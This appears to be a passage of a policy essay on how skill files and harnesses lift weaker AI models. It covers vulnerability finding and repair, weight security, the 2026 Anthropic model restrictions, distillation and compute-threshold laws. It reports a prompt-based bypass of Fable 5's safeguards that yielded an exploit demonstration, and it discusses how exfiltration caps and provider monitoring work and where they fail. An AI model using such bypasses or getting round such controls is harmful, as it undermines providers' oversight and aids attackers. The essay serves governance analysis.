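Open-weight models did not lead on every measure. GPT-5.6 Luna found slightly more flaws rated high or critical than GLM-5.3. False or unresolved reports, each of which takes someone time to deal with, made up 15.0% of GLM-5.3's security findings and 5.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The models also ran in different agent programs, which may also have affected the ranking.

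The study supports part of AISLE's claim by showing that open-weight models can find unknown vulnerabilities in real software when a harness directs their search. The study covers only one program, and it can't show that these models match Mythos, which it didn't test.

### How much of the gain came from text

Galea Curmi and Wilde also tested how much the instructions and background information mattered. They compared a minimal prompt with a detailed one that listed types of vulnerability and explained how to avoid false reports. In another test, they added a map of the program showing which functions call each other and where outside data can end up.

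The study's main result is that the weaker models benefited most. With flaws weighted by severity, the detailed prompt and map together raised Gemma's score by 86% over the minimal prompt, and GPT-5.5's by only 2%. Even then, Gemma's score was about a third of GPT-5.5's.

The headline combines two changes, and the separate results look different. The table shows confirmed security flaws per run, averaged over two runs.

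| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B (open-weight) | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |

The detailed prompt alone more than doubled the number of flaws GLM-5.1 found, and cut GPT-5.5's lead over it from 49.5 flaws to 15. Adding the map to that prompt helped only Gemma, and GLM-5.1 found far fewer flaws with the map than without it. So the mid-sized open-weight model came closer to the closed one mostly because of ordinary written instructions, which would fit easily in a skill file. The exact numbers are uncertain because each condition was run only twice. Galea Curmi and Wilde note that a model's total under the minimal prompt can shift by a third from one run to the next.

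Different models also caught different flaws. All the setups together found 265 flaws, but the best one found only 60% of these over its two runs. A person with several cheap models could therefore find flaws that a single better model misses.

### Building a harness for a weaker model

*Reinforcement Building* (Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues, 2026) studied the repair of vulnerabilities, a defensive task. Its method works much like SkillOpt, except that the editing model, or builder, can also change the agent's tools and add rules for when to interrupt the agent. The finished harness is a short, readable file.

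With Claude Opus 5.5 as the builder, the share of vulnerabilities that Gemma-4-31B repaired on the main benchmark rose from 45.5% to 77.7%. The builder's 13 sessions took 85 minutes and cost about $22. Training Gemma's weights further took 7.4 times as many practice runs to reach the same level. The share repaired by another open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, rose from 59.5% to 91.8%.

Much of the improvement came from fixing Gemma's bad habits. In its basic harness, Gemma often read the same code repeatedly until it ran out of steps, and it submitted no patch in 45% of its attempts. The builder noticed that Gemma did better when it wrote comments explaining its reasoning, so the builder required them before every command. That revision of the instructions raised success on the selection tasks by 32.5 points. In the finished harness, Gemma submitted a patch in almost every attempt.

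The gain depended on which model built the harness. Gemma improved from 41.5% to 48.0% with a harness it built itself, and to 68.2% with one built by Muse-Glimmer-30B, a model of similar size that anyone can download. A gain that large therefore doesn't require access to a closed model. But a harness built by Muse-Glimmer improved GPT-OSS-120B by less than 4 points, compared with 32 points for one built by Claude.

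Harnesses built for one model also had unpredictable effects on others. The one built for Muse-Glimmer-30B raised Gemma's success rate by 24.5 points and lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 12.2. This fits the results for skill files, where advice that compensates for one model's weaknesses can hinder another.

These results all come from fixing known vulnerabilities, where a program can check whether each fix works. They provide little evidence about how much a similar method would help an attacker, although Lbath and colleagues acknowledge that it could be used offensively too.

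### The ceiling and the floor

Considerable evidence supports the objection that the base model still sets the limit. GPT-5.5 stayed ahead of GLM 5.1 when both had skills, and several studies found that the stronger model gained more from them. On PatchBench, a harder repair benchmark, even the custom harness raised Gemma-4-31B's score only from 5.3% to 18.5%. If the danger comes from what the best systems can do, skill files for weaker models change little.

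Goemans and colleagues can still be right that raising the floor matters, because it lets more people reach a given level of capability. Suppose a task requires a model that can solve at least half of the SkillsBench tasks. Of the 15 models Li and colleagues tested in OpenHands, only GPT-5.5 qualifies without skills, but eight qualify with them, including four Chinese models. If the task requires 60%, only GPT-5.5 qualifies, and only with skills.

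The files matter most for governance at the first threshold. A company can refuse service to a user of its closed model, but not to someone running an open-weight model at home. If the files give several downloadable models the required ability, which only one closed model had before, the company can no longer control who uses it, even if its own model remains better.

More capable models do not directly make people more capable. Someone still needs the hardware to run a large model, a suitable file and a reason to use it, and many harmful projects also require materials or access that no file provides. A benchmark score of 50% also does not correspond to any particular danger. The count shows how quickly the number of models above a fixed score can grow, but not how many people would use them to do harm.

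A weaker model is also less of a disadvantage when a person can check the result and try again. If a model succeeds 30% of the time and each attempt is independent, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. For a model that succeeds 60% of the time, the chance is 99%. Repetition does not help a model that cannot do the task at all, and the base-model objection is strongest in that case.

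The kind of danger determines whether the abilities of freely available models matter more than those of the best restricted ones. In a race to find vulnerabilities, a defender with a better model keeps an advantage, and the same text files can help both sides. For a harmful task of fixed difficulty, an attacker only needs a model that is good enough, so a better restricted model elsewhere may offer no protection.

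## What can controls on model weights still achieve?

Controls on weights can still keep the strongest models away from people who shouldn't have them, and they make users go through a service whose provider can refuse requests. They do much less to stop a method from spreading once someone has written it down. A connection that could copy a typical skill file in half a millisecond would take more than a day to copy a very large model.

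Companies and governments use five main controls of this kind, each based on an assumption about where capability lies.

| Control | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Security against theft | The capability worth stealing is in the weights |
| Limited release | People without the strongest model cannot match what it does |
| Deciding whether to publish weights | Tests before publication show roughly what people will be able to do |
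| Export rules on weights | A capability stays in the country if the weights do |
| Restrictions on distillation | A weak model learns from a strong one through training |

### A terabyte and five kilobytes

Suppose a model has a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, so that the whole model takes up one terabyte. A thief who has broken into the data centre and can send out 10 megabytes per second needs

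10¹² bytes / 10⁷ bytes per second = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

The median SKILL.md file is 4.8 kilobytes and takes 0.00048 seconds to copy. The thief could copy about 208 million such files in the time it takes to copy the model.

Laboratories use the large size of model weights as a defence. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. A thief would need a long time to copy the weights out, which gives the company a chance to notice the unusual traffic and block it. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time.

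Lower limits on outgoing data don't help protect text. A cap of about 32 kilobytes per second would make the theft of the one-terabyte model last a full year, but the skill file would still get out in 0.15 seconds. Delaying the skill file by 28 hours would require a cap of one byte every 21 seconds, which is too slow for the model to give anyone a useful answer.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) states the principle behind such caps: if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. It also notes that text compresses much better than weights, so a laboratory could compress its models' answers and set a stricter cap. That would make weights even harder to steal, but it would help less with skill files, which a thief could also compress.

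The same limitation appears in a draft standard for defending laboratories against the most capable state attackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) would keep weights in isolated enclaves, with hardware that caps the outgoing data. It notes that this assumes a model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and calls for other controls where it is not. A skill file is no larger than an ordinary output, so a cap that lets outputs through would not stop it. To save bandwidth, the standard also suggests that the strong model could send out high-level experiment plans, which are close to being skill files, for less capable models outside the enclave to carry out.

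The draft also puts the enclaves inside a larger network that has no outside connection, which would stop text from leaving over a wire. But a company can't sell access over the internet to a model on such a network, so the arrangement suits internal research better than a commercial product.

Controls on staff also work better for weights than for instruction files. At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. These checks would be impractical for instructions that engineers' agents open all day. An employee can also remember the main steps of a method, but not a trillion numbers. Anthropic protects its other intellectual property through a separate part of its security programme, and a laboratory's private skill files would have to rely on similar measures.

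### The June 2026 restrictions

A company can also guard a model by choosing who may use it. Anthropic did this on 9 June 2026, when it released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive security work.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would disable both versions for all customers. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

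The order came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, found that GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also found that even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the exploit demonstration.

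The bypass was a text prompt. In its first statement, Anthropic described it as essentially a request to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. Nobody can withdraw a prompt that others already know, but the government could get the model switched off.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the order. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was an export regulation that lets the department tell a company it needs a licence when goods or technology might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

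Both grounds were open to challenge. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. The order also treated remote use of a model as an export, although the department had concluded in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department may not already have had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

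Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* adds that the department had regularly used private letters of this type to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also trained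 a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was restricted in a similar but milder way. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, and a recent executive order had called for a system in which companies could voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' early access. OpenAI objected to making such limits permanent because they would keep the best tools from defenders, among others. It scheduled the general release for 9 July (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*,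 2026).

While these limits were in force, other security systems kept finding vulnerabilities. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* reports that AISLE had found six of 18 recently disclosed vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model, had found one. AISLE's harness combines closed models with open ones that the company has fine-tuned, so it added more than text. The count doesn't show how much searching each system had done, so it is weak evidence about which was better.

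It does show that much bug-finding ability remained available after two models were restricted. Defenders therefore lost less than they might have feared, and the restrictions probably hindered attackers less than the government hoped. But finding bugs is only part of an attack. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above every other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and the curl count doesn't measure exploits. Limited release may still keep the most difficult attacks out of reach.

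Good public harnesses could also make a bypass less serious. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and one criterion is how far a bypass takes the user beyond widely available tools. If someone publishes a harness that gives an open-weight model the same ability, the bypass becomes less severe on this scale, even though the restricted model hasn't changed.

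### The US export rule on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, included a general requirement for a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains that the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and exempted all open-weight models. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight ones, presumably because restricting their export would achieve little when anyone could download a model at least as capable.

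Companies never had to comply with the rule, because in May 2025, days before the compliance date, the department told its officials not to enforce it. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the office that audits the government for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed it on 19 November 2026.

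The new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-based companies. The repeal leaves the United States without a general export rule on model weights.

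The government could still bring back a control on model weights. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish one defined by the technical features of the models it is concerned about. If the new rule kept the old exemption and judged models by their results, skill files would make it hard to apply. On SkillsBench, using the OpenHands harness, the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than the open-weight GLM 5.1 without skills, but GLM did clearly better when both had them. Gemini would therefore need a licence if the models were compared without skills, but would be exempt if they were compared with them.

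Any new licensing scheme might also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under US law and recommends building in free speech protections either way.

### Publishing weights means accepting every later scaffold

A developer who publishes weights gives people the model for use with every scaffold that exists and every one that anyone later invents. If p(θ, s) is the success rate of a model with weights θ in scaffold s, and S(t) is the set of scaffolds available at time t, then the best result anyone can get is

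A(t) = the largest p(θ, s) for any s in S(t).

Published scaffolds rarely disappear, because people keep copies. The set S(t) therefore grows, and A(t) can rise but not fall. The score a developer measures before publication is a lower limit on what the model will eventually do.

Gemma-4-31B, for example, became much better at repairing software vulnerabilities when it ran in a harness that Claude Opus 5.5 built for it after Google had published the weights. If the new ability had been dangerous, Google could have taken down its own download page, but it could not have deleted the copies on other people's machines.

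Closed models also gain from new scaffolds, but their providers can respond. Anthropic added its new classifier to Fable 5 within weeks of the Amazon report, and the change applied to every user at once. Users of published weights get such an update only if they choose to install it, and they can fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards. For this reason, Anthropic's security document acknowledges that a model might be unable to pass the company's misuse tests at all if Anthropic released the weights.

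Later scaffolds also bring benefits. AISLE's defensive system relies partly on open models that the company could adapt. Withholding weights prevents uses like this along with harmful ones, so the decision to release them depends on whether beneficial or harmful uses are likely to gain more from years of outside improvement.

### Passing on know-how without distillation

Distillation transfers abilities from one model to another through training. A developer sends a strong model many prompts x, collects its answers y, and adjusts a weaker model's weights θ to make those answers more likely. Formally, the training reduces the average of −log p(y | x, θ).

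American and Chinese officials disagree about whether distillation is legitimate. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. It also quoted a US official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

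A skill file can carry some of the same know-how without any training, as Gemini's files did for the open-weight Qwen model in *WikiSkill*. A rule that defines distillation as training on another model's outputs would not cover this. Contract terms might, if they were broad enough to include instructions for a rival model. But they would bind the customer who obtained the file, and probably not a stranger who later copied it from a public site.

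Transferring capability through written instructions is also harder to detect than distillation. Large-scale distillation needs a great many answers, and a provider can look for accounts that request them. Claude's work on Gemma's harness cost about $22. A bill of that size is typical of ordinary programming work, and people usually have innocent reasons to ask for clear instructions that a less capable assistant can follow.

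Distillation can change how a model responds across a wide range of tasks, while a skill file covers one kind of task. A Chinese developer that wants a better general model would have reason to distil with or without skill files. A skill file may be enough for someone who needs help with a single task.

A laboratory that wants to guard against both has to treat the text its models produce as valuable. Thiergart and colleagues do this in their draft standard, whose list of assets to protect includes outputs that others could use for distillation, as well as research and software that could help an adversary develop similar capabilities. A laboratory can protect such text while using it only internally, but customers can keep any model answers it sells them.

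### What the model still contributes

A skill file only works if a model reads it and is capable enough to follow it. Limited capability is probably why Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained so little from skills on SkillsBench. Li and colleagues also found that agents usually opened the skills for their task, and that many of the remaining failures happened after the agent had opened the files.

Skill files often help strong models too, so a thief who stole GPT-5.5's weights could also use every public skill file that works with it. Goemans and colleagues argue that complex scaffolds can bring larger gains when the base model is better. If so, good skill files make the strongest weights more valuable to thieves and strengthen the case for guarding them.

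Keeping weights secret also lets the provider monitor how a model is used and cut off access. When someone uses a skill file with a closed model, the file's text passes through the provider's servers, where classifiers can examine both the instructions and the model's replies. Goemans and colleagues mention a complex scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code in autumn 2025. Because the group ran it on Anthropic's model, Anthropic could see what the group was doing and block it. With stolen or published weights, the group could have run the same scaffold on its own machines, where Anthropic could not have monitored it.

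In many cases, what weight controls provide is time before freely available models can do the same thing. Suppose that such models solve 40% of a test for some dangerous ability, that their score rises by 4 points a month, and that the danger begins at 60%. These numbers are invented. Guarding a stronger model then gives five months in which to prepare. If a skill file adds u points to the free models' score, the time left is

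(60 − 40 − u) / 4 months.

A file that adds 12 points leaves two months of protection, and one that adds 20 leaves none. If the danger begins at 90% instead, the 12-point file shortens the protection from 12.5 months to 9.5. Weight controls are therefore most useful for abilities that freely available models are still far from having, even with the best instruction files written so far.

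## What happens to rules that count training compute?

A skill file cannot push a model over a legal threshold for training compute, because adding text to a prompt does not train the model's weights. The European Union, California and New York all use such thresholds to identify the models that need the strictest oversight. A model below the threshold stays below it even if a scaffold greatly improves its results. The EU can still designate such a model for the strictest oversight case by case, and it regulates some finished AI systems according to their use.

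### What the laws count

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but must supply the evidence.

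The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate total training compute. Providers count the compute used for pre-training (the first and largest training run), fine-tuning and generating private synthetic training data, including data they later discard. They can leave out evaluations, failed experiments that contributed only to the researchers' knowledge, and the training of a parent model used in distillation.

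California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, including those used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" to the model, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's RAISE Act originally also covered any model distilled from a frontier model. The state dropped that clause in March 2026 and adopted California's approach, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

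| Law | Threshold | Who has the main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | the model's provider | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | January 2027 |

A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If Illinois counts compute the way the other laws in this table do, its threshold will not cover skill files either.

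The EU and California count more compute than some supporters of thresholds recommend. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends counting only pre-training. Heim and Koessler argue that the known relationship between compute and performance concerns pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total, or 14% in the largest typical case they found. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, which would mean recalculating the total each time. The choice between the two methods makes no difference for skill files.

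### Why a skill file adds nothing to the total

Writing a skill file by hand uses no training compute, and optimising one automatically uses very little. Even if a court regarded the file as a "material modification" under California's law, the longest SkillOpt run on the earlier example of a 100-billion-weight model would add less than a two-millionth of the compute threshold.

Under a separate EU test, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission judges the size of the change mainly by compute, and its working criterion is whether the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. A skill file involves no training, so it would not meet this criterion even if it greatly improved what the model can do. If the company cannot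 find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other.

The guidelines also distinguish modifying a model from building it into a system, and they mention control over the weights as an important factor in deciding who modified a model. Adding a prompt, skill file or harness therefore looks more like building a system than modifying a model. This reading is uncertain because the guidelines are not binding and the one-third criterion is only indicative. The EU's Court of Justice could decide that a harness that transforms what a model can do counts as a modification.

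New York's wording is less ambiguous. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a frontier developer is "a person who has trained" a frontier model. This appears to exclude a company that only builds a harness around another company's model.

### Duties that can reach the finished system

The EU can classify a model as posing systemic risk even when its training compute is below the threshold. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Q&A that predates the guidelines, acknowledges that such models may pose systemic risks through "scaffolding". When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission can consider test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools. The Commission's later answers about AI agents add that autonomy and tool use can be decisive.

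This power could cover a model that becomes dangerous because of a skill file, but it would be slow to use against a file that works with many models. The Commission would have to notice the problem, or receive an alert from its scientific panel, and then show that each model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The duties would fall on the companies that provide the models, not on the author of the file.

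The EU AI Act's rules for AI systems apply regardless of training compute. A company that builds a model into a product and sells it in the EU may be the provider of that system. If the Act lists the product's purpose as high-risk, the company has to manage risks, keep logs and arrange human oversight. These duties start later than planned, in December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

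Suppose a company adds a skill file that makes a general office agent rank job applicants. Employment is one of the Act's high-risk areas, so the file may turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that whoever makes such a change may become the system's new provider. The provider's duties would come from the new purpose, so they would be the same even if the agent ranked applicants badly. A file that made the same agent much better at finding software vulnerabilities might not put it in any high-risk area.

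Someone who only publishes a skill file has probably not supplied an AI system. The Commission describes a system as a model plus further components, such as a user interface, and the file contains no model. The person who installs the file completes the system, often on a private computer.

The state laws apply to scaffolds mainly through the risks that large developers must consider. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model could contribute to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or cause at least $1 billion in damage, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A disaster that someone causes with a frontier model in a scaffold could fall within that definition, but the same disaster would not if the model was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, because the definition refers only to frontier models.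 The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, which could require further legislation.

### Below the line in law, above it in performance

Take a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU threshold. Someone writes a scaffold with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on a certain task. On that task, the model then performs like one trained with

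5 × 5 × 10²⁴ = 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is two and a half times the threshold. In law its training compute is still 5 × 10²⁴.

Now suppose another company fine-tunes the same model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and barely improves it. That is more than a third of the original compute, so under the Commission's criterion the company becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model. It has to document what it changed, while the company with the better scaffold does not.

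The scaffolded model in this example may still be less dangerous than one trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because more training usually improves a model on many kinds of task, whereas a scaffold may help with only one. Models at that level are also no longer among the best. Davidson and colleagues put the training compute of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission compares models with the most advanced ones of the time and expects that standard to rise. The scaffold would therefore matter most if the task itself were dangerous, such as a step in making a weapon.

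### Lowering the threshold to leave room

One remedy is to leave a margin for later improvements. Davidson and colleagues proposed such a margin, which they call a safety buffer, for tests of dangerous capabilities. A developer would begin protective measures at a level below the one it considers dangerous, so that the model would remain safe if someone later improved it. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in as few as 10% of attempts, and the warning level as reached once the model passed half of the tasks.

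A regulator could apply the same idea to training compute by dividing the threshold T by the expected gain g:

new threshold = T / g.

With g = 5, the EU threshold would fall to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule would then cover the model in the example, but it would also cover many others.

| Expected gain | EU threshold | California and New York threshold | How much earlier the leading models passed it |
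|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 years |
| 20 | 5 × 10²³ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 years |
| 100 | 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 3.3 years |

The last column assumes that the training compute of leading models grows fourfold each year, the historical rate Heim and Koessler report. At that rate, a buffer of 20 would extend the strictest duties to models as large as the leading ones were about two years before any model reached the current threshold. It would also cover new models of that size from much smaller companies. The Commission estimated that training at 10²⁵ FLOP costs tens of millions of euros. If cost is proportional to compute, training at a twentieth of that level would cost perhaps one to five million euros.

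The guidelines give the training compute of eight small models, most with between 1 and 4 billion weights. One of them, a language model with a billion weights, took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so a buffer of 20 would place it in the systemic-risk category. A buffer of 100 would place at least six of the eight there. The threshold would then equal the 10²³ FLOP at which the Commission starts to regard a language model as general-purpose, so a separate category for the riskiest models would have almost no purpose.

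The calculation also looks much more exact than it is. Providers must estimate training compute to within 30%, but the value of g could be wrong by a factor of ten. The earlier rough estimates for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 differed by about that much. Gains from separate improvements also probably don't multiply. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns when several improvements serve the same task, so two improvements worth 5x and 4x on their own may be worth less than 20x together.

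A buffer on capability avoids the conversion into compute and covers only models that come close to a dangerous ability. Suppose the danger begins when an agent scores 60% on a test of dangerous abilities, and the regulator expects later skill files to add 20 points. Protective measures would then start at 40%. But on one SkillsBench task, skills raised the pass rate by more than 80 points, which no reasonable margin would have covered. This buffer also requires testing every model that might be close to the limit, work that a compute threshold is supposed to reduce.

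How large the buffer should be depends partly on how a model is released. Davidson and colleagues think developers may need a smaller buffer if they monitor how customers use the model and can stop risky uses. Developers can't do this once they publish the weights, so an open-weight model would need a larger buffer than a closed model with the same score.

### The case for thresholds as a first filter

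Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a way to select models for closer inspection. Evaluations and risk assessments would then determine which safeguards a model needs. Training compute is easy to calculate, a developer can estimate it before training begins, and a cloud company can check it from outside. They add that because compute is linked to cost, a threshold keeps small companies out of rules meant for the best-funded ones. They agree that compute is a crude measure of capability and an even cruder measure of risk.

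The defence of compute thresholds cites estimates that improvements after pre-training, such as scaffolds, can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would. A two-stage system can account for scaffolds in its second stage, when evaluators can give a model good tools and instructions. But a model below the compute threshold never reaches that stage, so the defence works only if few such models become dangerous once people add scaffolds.

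How useful a training-compute threshold is depends on the danger. It can probably still identify the most capable models, but it is much less useful for a harmful task of fixed difficulty, which many smaller models may be able to do with a good skill file.

Heim and Koessler also argue that thresholds are hard to evade, because training with less compute usually produces a weaker model. They accept that better algorithms weaken the link between compute and capability, but expect this to happen gradually. Skill files can weaken the link suddenly, because anyone can copy a good one the day it appears.

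### Ord's argument about computation during use

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that inference gain could break the whole approach, because the extra computation a model does while it works does not count towards a training threshold. As a rule of thumb, Ord suggests

log₁₀(effective training compute) = log₁₀(training compute) + 0.7 × log₁₀(increase in computation during use).

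If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP used 10,000 times as much computation for each task, it would perform like a model trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above every threshold in this section. The exponent rises from 24 to 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The factor of 0.7 is uncertain, since estimates in Ord's sources range from 0.5 to 1. Many methods also stop improving well before they use 10,000 times the computation.

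Legislators could also count computation during use. Ord sees a serious problem with this, because a rule meant to identify dangerous models would then depend on how each person uses them. Legislators could instead set a second, lower threshold, for example 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. Ord thinks this might keep the thresholds workable, but would make the rules more complicated and less clear-cut.

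Skill files cause the same mismatch without a large increase in computation. In Xu and Wu's experiment, skills helped GPT-5.4 Mini without noticeably raising its token use, so Ord's formula would give no improvement. To account for a scaffold with a compute-equivalent gain of 5, the formula would need a separate term of log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.7, as much as it gives for ten times the computation.

Ord expects heavy computation during use to make open-weight models less attractive and less dangerous, since every user would have to pay for it. A skill file costs nothing to copy, so it makes them more attractive and more dangerous. A cloud company might notice a customer who buys 10,000 times the usual computation for a task, but it may not notice one who uses a better instruction file.

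### Hooker's wider criticism

Hooker, an AI researcher, criticised compute thresholds more broadly in 2024. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), Hooker argued that more training compute does not reliably mean more risk, that the relationship between the two keeps changing, and that thresholds ignore what people do with a model after training. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had identified real problems but misdescribed existing laws, which use thresholds mostly to trigger scrutiny.

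Skill files support Hooker's criticism of compute as a measure of danger. They weaken Heim and Koessler's reply less, because a better measure would also have to be cheap and available before training, when a regulator cannot know which files people will write later. Ansari takes a middle position, arguing that thresholds remain useful for selecting models but that how people run those models needs separate rules. Writing better instructions would be a fifth way to get frontier capabilities from a model below the threshold, in addition to the four that Ansari cites from Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computation when the model runs.

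### Would perplexity be a better yardstick?

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

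For a test text of N tokens x₁ to x_N,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log p(xᵢ | the tokens before xᵢ, θ)).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. The model would have the same perplexity if it had split its probability equally among four possible tokens at each step.

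Perplexity has a clear advantage over training compute because it measures what training achieved instead of what it consumed, so a developer could not avoid the limit by finding a more efficient algorithm. It is also linked to capability, since its logarithm is the average prediction error, or loss, and Heim and Koessler note that models with a lower loss tend to be more capable.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), giving Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offering to collaborate. Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text.

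A company at the limit would have a similar reason to invest in scaffolds. Publishing a skill file doesn't change the model's weights or the test text, so its perplexity stays the same. GPT-6.2 Astra has one perplexity on any given text, but its ARC-AGI-3 score depended heavily on the harness.

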